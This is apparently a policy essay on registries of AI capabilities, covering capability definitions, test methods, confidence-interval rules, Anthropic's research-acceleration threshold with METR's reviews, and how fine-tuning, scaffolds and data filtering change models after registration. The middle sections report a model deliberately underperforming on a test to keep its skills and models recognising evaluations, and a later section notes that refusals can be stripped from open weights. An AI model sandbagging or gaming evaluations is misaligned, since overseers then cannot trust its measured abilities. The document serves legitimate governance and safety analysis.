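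California's full duties apply only to large developers of large models, so falling below either threshold avoids them. Toner and Fist described two other ways to combine criteria. A law could set a threshold that covers few models, then add models below it based on other criteria, such as number of users or results on tests of dangerous abilities. Or it could cover many models and let developers earn an exemption, as the CFE Treaty did with vehicles that shared a troop carrier's hull. The EU uses parts of both, since the Commission can add a model below 10²⁵ FLOP and a provider can argue that one above it should be excluded.

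## How to define and measure a reportable AI capability

Regulators can apply laws based on compute or company size without deciding what a model can do. A registry of capabilities would require them to decide, and everyday phrases are too broad to help much. For example, "able to assist with a cyberattack" describes both a textbook on computer networks and a system that breaks into a bank unaided.

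### The parts of a capability statement

Two testers can expect to reach the same answer only if they work from the same five-part statement. The example in this table is a model that finds security flaws.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model must do | Find an unknown flaw in a program and write working instructions that exploit it |
| Level of success | How often it must succeed | In at least half of 100 programs |
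| Baseline | What people achieve without the model | A professional with a week and no AI succeeds in 20 |
| Conditions | Tools, time, attempts and safeguards | Ten attempts at each program, standard hacking tools, no safety filters |
| Tester | Who ran the test and with what access | A government institute that chose the programs itself |

Changing any one part can move the same model into or out of a registry, much as a missile's range depends on its payload.

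The level of success needs particular care when one success is enough to cause harm. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that breaks into a test network 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 92 percent chance in fifty. A hacker who spends little on each try and can see when one has worked may care only about the last figure. The rate for a single try matters more for someone making a chemical, who uses up materials and time on every attempt.

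The baseline separates what the model adds from what people could already do. Without one, a registry would fill up with models that can repeat what is in a library. The baseline also needs a date, because people now routinely work with AI, and outperforming "a person using ordinary tools" becomes harder each year as those tools improve.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

Governments have mostly left these definitions to the developers. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

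The table compares three of them: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). The dates matter because Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background; separately, replacing scarce top specialists for a well-funded team that designs new weapons | "High": meaningful help to novices with known threats. "Critical": help to experts with dangerous new ones, or production without people | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
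| Hacking | No threshold in its table | "High": automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of practical flaws | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replacing all research staff at up to five times their cost, or doubling the pace of progress | "High": like giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer. "Critical": full automation, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time | Progress substantially faster than the historical rate, or full automation of any team at about the same cost |

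The word "critical" means different things in two of these columns. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", whereas OpenAI uses "Critical" only for the higher of its two thresholds. A model that gives amateurs serious help with a known pathogen could therefore reach a critical level at Google DeepMind but only "High" at OpenAI. A registrar who asked both companies to declare "critical capabilities" would get mismatched answers.

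The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those models could already explain a good deal of biology, so a given model adds more when measured against OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

Suppose two laboratories have identical AI systems that triple the pace of their AI research. A laboratory using Anthropic's definition would have crossed the threshold, which is double the previous pace, but one using OpenAI's would not have reached "Critical" on speed, which requires roughly five times the previous pace. Now suppose a system could do all the researchers' work at four times their cost. Anthropic would count this as full automation, but it would not meet Google DeepMind's condition of comparable cost.

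Definitions also shift within one company. In March 2025 Anthropic divided its AI research threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The threshold in the 2026 policy is the ability to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, a much higher bar. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. A registry that recorded only "threshold not met" each year would not show these changes.

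None of the three frameworks includes all five parts of a statement. They describe tasks, sometimes with a baseline, but mostly don't specify the level of success or the testing conditions. Anthropic acknowledges this and says it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Leaving this open lets the company consider unforeseen evidence, but an outsider who applies the threshold cannot be sure of reaching the same answer as Anthropic.

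### Four kinds of measurement

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers usually begin with a low-effort comparison between a new model and an older one that they already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, they may stop there. Otherwise they test for a skill that experts regard as the bottleneck for an attacker, or simulate a large part of an attack. The evidence comes from four main kinds of measurement.

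**Question benchmarks** give models and people the same written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025 has 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. Such tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they do not measure whether a model's advice enables anyone to complete the laboratory work.

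**Agent tasks** give a model tools and a goal, then check whether it reaches the goal. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In a study published in March 2026, the best attempt by any of seven models completed 22 steps. A month later the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A declaration would also have to state that no defenders were watching the network.

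**Time horizons** turn agent tasks into a scale. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, records how long skilled people need for each task and then fits a curve to the model's results. A simple version is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The same model could therefore be called an eight-hour model at a 50 percent success threshold or a two-hour model at an 80 percent threshold.

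Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on the tasks used. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its task set with a larger one, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Going from five hours to forty takes three doublings, so the forecast date for passing a forty-hour threshold would be more than three months earlier, though no model had changed. METR also noted that the new set had few tasks that the latest models could not do. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A test that nearly every model passes can still show that a model has a capability, but a registry cannot use it to record anything above that level.

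**Trials with and without the model** measure the baseline directly. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them tasks that resemble the steps in producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second completed the core sequence, and chance could easily explain the difference. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

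The virology test and the trial examined models of roughly the same period. On the test, a model outscored nearly all the experts, while in the trial, AI gave novices no clear help. If a law defined the capability as answering experts' questions, models of mid-2025 would have had it, but if it defined the capability as helping a beginner do lab work, the evidence would have been inconclusive. Better models have appeared since, so neither result describes today's systems, but the two kinds of measurement are likely to disagree again.

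Trials are also becoming harder to run. METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025. When it repeated the experiment with newer tools, more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that this probably made AI look less useful than it was, and that programmers who ran several AI agents at once could not give reliable times. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. It thought the tools probably did speed people up more by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much. If a registry defines a capability by comparison with people working without AI, it may eventually struggle to find such people, and would then have to rely on baselines recorded earlier.

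### What elicitation adds

A test result depends on both the model and the effort testers put into it. In the network study, the AI Security Institute found that raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker could do the same with more money and no special skill. In 2025, Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere found that eight hours of computing on one advanced chip improved a model's results on a smaller hacking test by more than 40 percent, through methods such as repeated attempts, better prompts and further training.

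The Frontier Model Forum recommends using the same prompting methods on every model in a comparison, varying the questions, and checking whether a low score comes from inability or from refusals to answer. Refusals matter a great deal in dangerous subjects, because a model with strong safety training may refuse to answer most of a biology test even if it knows the answers. A declaration based on that score would reflect the model's safety training rather than its capability.

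Testers cannot try everything, so a capability statement has to limit the testing effort it covers. One sensible limit is what a person who wanted to misuse the model could do with the resources available to them. If the model is available only through the developer's website, that person could use prompts, tools and many attempts. If the weights are open, they could also fine-tune the model.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. That September, Anthropic reported that in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be undergoing a test.

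A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it affects the model's answers. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it find a document stating that its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50 percent. It scored 34 percent, compared with 99 percent when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because the experimenters set up the incentive, this is evidence that models can underperform on purpose, but not of how often they do. Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

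A failed test is weaker evidence that an AI capability is absent than a passed test is that it is present. A developer could declare a low score in good faith for a model that is more capable than the score suggests. A government can also make a weapon look weaker than it is, for instance by flying a missile with half-empty tanks, but it knows that it has done so. High scores can mislead too, when the test questions have leaked into the training data, but testers can guard against that by writing new questions.

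### 46 successes out of 100

Suppose a law requires a report on any model that can exploit flaws in at least 50 percent of a defined class of programs. Testers draw 100 such programs at random, and the model succeeds on 46. They give the model a better scaffold, and it succeeds on 58.

Because the 100 programs are only a sample, each score has a margin of error. A 95 percent confidence interval is approximately:

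p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of successes and n is the number of programs. For 46 successes, the interval is 0.46 ± 0.098, or 36 to 56 percent. For 58, it is 0.58 ± 0.097, or 48 to 68 percent. Both intervals include 50 percent, so the law has to include a rule for deciding whether the model is reportable.

| Rule | 46 successes | 58 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Report if the score is at least 50 | Not reportable | Reportable |
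| Report only if the whole interval is above 50 percent (60 or more successes) | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Report unless the whole interval is below 50 percent (40 or fewer successes) | Reportable | Reportable |

The middle rule puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and the last puts it on the developer. Testing more programs would narrow the disagreement, but cutting the margin of error to five points takes about 385 programs, and two points takes about 2,400. Testing that many is feasible with written questions but expensive with tasks on which an agent works for hours.

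The model is the same in both tests, so the better scaffold revealed an ability that the first test missed. If the statement covers what the model can do with the best scaffold testers find within a set budget, the score is 58, not 46. The model is then reportable under both the simple rule and the rule that favours caution. The CFE Treaty's treatment of look-alikes and START's warhead numbers would suggest the cautious rule, since the developer can run more tests and the public cannot. The model would be left out only if the regulator had to prove the case.

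A developer could reasonably object that testers who try enough scaffolds will eventually get a high score by luck. If they test ten scaffolds that each have a true success rate of 46 percent, using a different sample of 100 programs for each, the best score will be about 54 percent on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of programs and measuring it on another.

They should also compare results program by program. Suppose the higher-scoring scaffold solved 15 programs that the first had failed, but failed three that the first had solved, for a net gain of 12. If the scaffolds were really equal, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. If it instead solved 30 new programs and lost 18, the net gain would be the same, but chance could easily explain it.

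### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic faced a similar borderline result in 2026 over its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. The baseline is the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

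A doubled rate means two years' progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase. At double the rate, a year would bring 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Several figures for the same company show how far apart such measures can be:

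| What the figure measures | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Code that contributors added per day, spring 2026 | 8 |
| Researchers' output, estimated from that code | More than 2 |
| Staff members' own guesses in informal polls, October 2026 | Up to 12 |
| Progress on benchmarks since October 2025 | 1.9 |

The estimate of researchers' output comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues partly disagreed with the assumptions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a large gain for researchers might only double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reasons that progress depends on both better algorithms and computing, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing for experiments.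 If these two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also become harder to find, Cotra puts the gain needed by late 2026 at perhaps ten times, with great uncertainty. A company that declared "AI has doubled our research" without naming the measure could be referring to almost anything in the table.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more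 informative than "less than two".

Early in November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A document published a day earlier on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the document assessed a single model and the amendment described where the company's research is heading.

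The episode is useful to registry drafters because of the words "observe or expect". A developer that must also report what it expects gains less by avoiding a test than a state did under the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles. The EU's notification duty is also forward-looking, but a provider can calculate compute in advance, while outsiders can't easily check a forecast of capability. Anthropic's declaration concerned no particular model, so a registry organised by model would have had no place for it.

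### METR's reviews

METR examined Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026, with varying access.

| Subject and date of review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (May) | The report and some non-public material | Asked for no comment on specific redactions | Risk very low, but the report did not show it |
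| Misaligned models, August report (October) | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk probably low; evidence far from adequate |
| Automated research, August report (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Risk low, but a warning threshold may already have been crossed |
| Pace of research (November) | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Progress about twice as fast |

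In the May review, METR (2026) found that the company had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of automation supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the February report depended substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal test suites. A registrar who checked only whether the declaration was right would have accepted it and missed the faulty reasoning.

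The October review examined whether models might secretly work against their developers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. Such a finding becomes less reliable as the models improve, so a registry entry based on it would need a renewal date.

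For the November assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Their main public measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold, as with the 58 successes. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

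The result also depended on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the acceleration appears only when Anthropic's internal models are included. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggested, as one explanation, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper. It also warned that the index covers well-specified tasks and may not reflect progress on broader work.

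Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold, Cotra concluded from METR's figures that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar but more cautious conclusion about the mid-July models.

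Readers of the public assessment cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. CFE inspectors faced a similar restriction when escorts covered a vehicle's radios, but they could still see for themselves whether a squad would fit. Readers of METR's assessment have to trust the reviewers who saw the evidence.

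METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes that trust easier, though it used the company's models for free in the work. Anthropic could also decline METR's requests for information. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and lets them criticise it publicly. But it requires a review only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the AI research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in the company's governance structure, asks for one. A review requested by the Trust may stay private. Under a literal reading of the policy, the November declaration would not by itself require a review of Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

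A confidential registry could remove part of the conflict between secrecy and checking. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of their training methods and computing only to governments. Evidence of dangerous capabilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports. Anthropic said it made the redactions because rivals could use the information, but under this scheme that would not justify withholding it from a regulator. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report. The regulator would still need staff able to judge the evidence, and Kolt and colleagues say governments have yet to build that capacity.

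## Changes to an AI system after it has been registered

An entry in an AI registry describes a system as it was when the developer filed the entry. Weapons also change after states declare them, and the United States and Russia argued for years over bombers that could be converted back to carrying nuclear bombs. But only the US Air Force could rewire its B-52s, whereas developers, customers and anyone who has downloaded the weights can add abilities to an AI model, sometimes within a day and usually without any change that outsiders can see.

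| Change | Who can make it | Usual cost | How a registrar could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights, and customers of companies that sell fine-tuning | Under 1 percent of the original training compute | From the company hosting the model; for open weights, only if the modifier reports it |
| New tools or a better scaffold | Any user who can program | Mostly programmers' time | Hardly at all, because nobody alters the model |
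| More computing at run time | Any user willing to pay | Up to hundreds of times the normal price of a task | From the hosting company's billing records |
| Update by the provider | The provider | Whatever it chooses to spend | From the provider, if a rule makes it report updates |
| Removal of safeguards | Anyone with the weights, and some fine-tuning customers | Very little | From the hosting company, if it checks |
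| Combination with other models | Anyone with access to both | The price of using them | Hardly at all, because each provider sees only its own part |

### Gains expressed as training compute

Improvements of such different kinds are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

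Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute an unimproved model would have needed to match the improved model's score.

In one study, researchers trained a checking model to grade 100 attempted answers to each maths problem and submit the best. With the checker, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 outscored a version that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the checker improved results by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. Training the checker used about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but producing and grading the extra answers meant that each problem took about 200 times as much compute to solve.

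Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed raised performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. If a model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and someone fine-tuned it with 1 percent more compute, a compute-based registry would show 4.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the fine-tuning improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model would perform on the relevant test like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's notification threshold.

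A registrar could not just multiply every entry by five, however. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Most gains are also narrow. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned maths and science text produced a gain of more than 67-fold on the hardest maths test but only about fivefold on easier ones, and a model that learns to use a calculator gets no better at history.

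One proposal is a "safety buffer", in which precautions begin at a lower level of ability than the one people consider dangerous. A registry could similarly require a report before a model reaches the level of concern, to allow for later improvements to the model.

### Gains measured since 2025

Recent experiments have produced different estimates of how much fine-tuning adds. *CyberFactory* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computer-checkable exercises made from public records of real software flaws. With a one-hour limit, the model's score on CyberGym, a test built from real flaws, rose from 29.6 to 58.1 percent, 6.4 points above Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the same scaffold.

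*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to solve hacking puzzles and also tried using more computing power at run time. Neither helped much, and no method added more than four percentage points. The researchers thought this was because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. Most of its remaining failures came from weaknesses in that general skill, which more hacking practice did not fix.

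The two results are compatible if the gain depends on how much the original developer has already drawn out of the model. Evidence from *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), in which researchers had stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones, supports this explanation. The average score of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 0.488 to 0.750. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash, which started higher, rose only from 0.761 to 0.871 and did worse on some tasks it had already handled well. The researchers concluded that the scaffolds mainly brought out skills the models already had but used unreliably.

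If that pattern holds generally, entries for small, cheap models will go out of date faster than entries for flagship models. Registries that use compute thresholds would exempt many of those small models. The three studies used different tests, so the evidence for the pattern is suggestive at best.

The AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated network showed that run-time computing can matter more than it did for gpt-oss. Some developers say they allow for later improvements when they assess a model, but they don't always explain how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's explanation at 25 percent. One criticism was that the company had not dealt with reasoning models, whose abilities users can often raise just by paying for more computing.

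Combining models is the hardest change to record. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, one model wrote the scaffold programs that made another more capable. A user can also divide a task, sending the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong hosted model and the rest to an open model without safeguards. A registry could have accurate entries for both models and still not show what the pair can do.

### When the provider changes its own model

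A provider can replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, so users may notice only that the answers have changed. An announced update shows more clearly how large such a change can be. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and followed it with K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base and differs mainly in its later training, especially in its much greater use of reinforcement learning.

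Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. If Moonshot had made the same change to a hosted product without announcing it, a registry entry from July would have been badly wrong by October.

The EU's rules would treat the two as one model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines count anything the original provider does to a model after the main training run has begun as part of the same model's life cycle, never as the creation of a new model. The provider therefore doesn't have to notify the Commission again after each update. It must keep its technical documents up to date, so the AI Office could learn about a jump in ability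 by requesting them, but the public list of models would stay the same.

This makes sense for paperwork, since providers update their models constantly and remain responsible for all the versions. But the public learns little from a list of names if a model's abilities can more than double in three months under the same name.

### Open weights

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. It is also less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than a company that hosts its model, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out.

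People other than the developer routinely alter open models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes how users fine-tune them for particular languages or subjects, compress them to run on cheaper computers, train smaller models on their outputs and upload the results to public sites such as Hugging Face. A registrar could search those sites for altered versions, but would miss any that people kept private, which are more likely to include the dangerous ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tools for monitoring open models after release as an unsolved problem.

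Safeguards are especially easy to remove. According to *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), anyone with a model's weights can undo its refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning or a single edit, because the model still has the underlying ability.

Hosted models can also lose their safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove them from both Meta's open Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune but not download. The paper uses this to argue that restricting open weights leaves the basic weakness in place. The argument is partly right, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect its customers' training data, test the result and close an account, while a publisher of open weights cannot.

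An entry for an open model would therefore be more useful if it described what the model can do after a determined person has altered it. OpenAI tested for this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger version as an attacker might, then ran its usual tests for biological, chemical and hacking abilities on the result. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports OpenAI's conclusion that even this altered version did not reach the company's "High" level. That conclusion depended on the fine-tuning methods available in 2025, so a registry entry based on it would need a date.

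A government has a short period to check such a claim before anyone can download the weights. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly evaluated its hacking abilities (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A registry could make this period compulsory by requiring the entry some weeks before the developer publishes the weights.

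### Filtered training data

Developers can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model so that there is less for anyone to recover. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, AsiaOne reported.

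| Model | Share of software-flaw tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open rival | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filter removed 9.5 points of a gain of about 57. That put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, but the released model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. The effect was probably small because finding and exploiting flaws draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. If Maier's account is right, the base model had also finished most of its training before work on K3.1 Pro began, so filtering the later material could not remove what K3 had already learned.

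The best evidence on whether fine-tuning can restore filtered abilities comes from smaller models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on sensitive biology from the training data, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

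O'Brien and colleagues did not claim the protection was permanent. They wrote that the amount of fine-tuning they tested was not very large in absolute terms, and that somebody able to do that much could probably do more. They expected the main obstacle to be assembling good training material, which takes money and expertise. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the question or through a search tool, though the model adds less in that case because the person already has the information.

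Filtering training data seems to give weaker protection in larger models in one respect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. However, filtering's advantage over suppressing capabilities after training grew with model size.

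Developers may be able to make it harder to fine-tune a dangerous capability into a model by combining data filtering with training that pushes the model away from the subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out medical documents and also interrupted training at intervals to push the model away from medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, then needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's score on medical text. Even so, the fine-tuning used only about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training.

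Filtering therefore makes an ability harder to restore, but not impossible. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* notes that, at the extreme, anyone with enough compute can train a new model from scratch. The paper also tested methods for removing an ability after training, but none of them both withstood fine-tuning and left useful related skills intact.

These findings mostly concern knowledge, and hacking is more of a skill, so they may not carry over to Moonshot's model. The 28.5-point gain in *CyberFactory* was three times the loss from Moonshot's filter, although on a different model and test. There is even less experience with biological models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers of these models had adopted filtering before anyone had established how well it withstands tampering.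 A registrar who recorded a filtered ability simply as "absent" would make the mistake that Russia accused the United States of making with the converted bombers.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a rule for changes to systems in the high-risk fields, and the Commission has a separate rule for changes to models. Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The system then needs a new assessment.

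Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on recent applications. If the software's original assessment described the retraining and set limits on it, the monthly updates don't count as a substantial modification. If a customer adapts the software to decide which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed, and the customer may become the provider.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that this rule is particularly difficult to apply to general-purpose systems and agents, because their intended purpose is harder to determine. A gain in ability does not by itself change a system's intended purpose. A general assistant that gains the ability to break into networks is still sold as a general assistant, so the rule would be of little use to a capability registry.

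Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply come under them only if their design later changes significantly. This gives firms a reason to avoid redesigning old products, or to describe a redesign as minor.

### The one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one when the alteration causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", as quoted by PYMNTS. The Commission's indicative test is whether the alteration used more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The rule was unchanged in August 2026, when *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*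 (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) discussed it.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and was trained on 50 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation of 6 FLOP per weight per token, its training took 6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A third of that is 10²⁵ FLOP. The table applies the rule to several hypothetical changes.

| Change to the model | Compute used | Share of original | New model? |
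|---|---|---|---|
| A security firm fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of hacking examples, and its score on a hacking test rises from 30 to 60 percent | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% | No |
| A company gives it a fifth as much training again, about what DeepSeek added to V3 to make R1 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | No |
| A company trains it further on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes |
| The original developer does the same | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | No |
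| A user builds a scaffold that doubles its hacking score | None | 0% | No |

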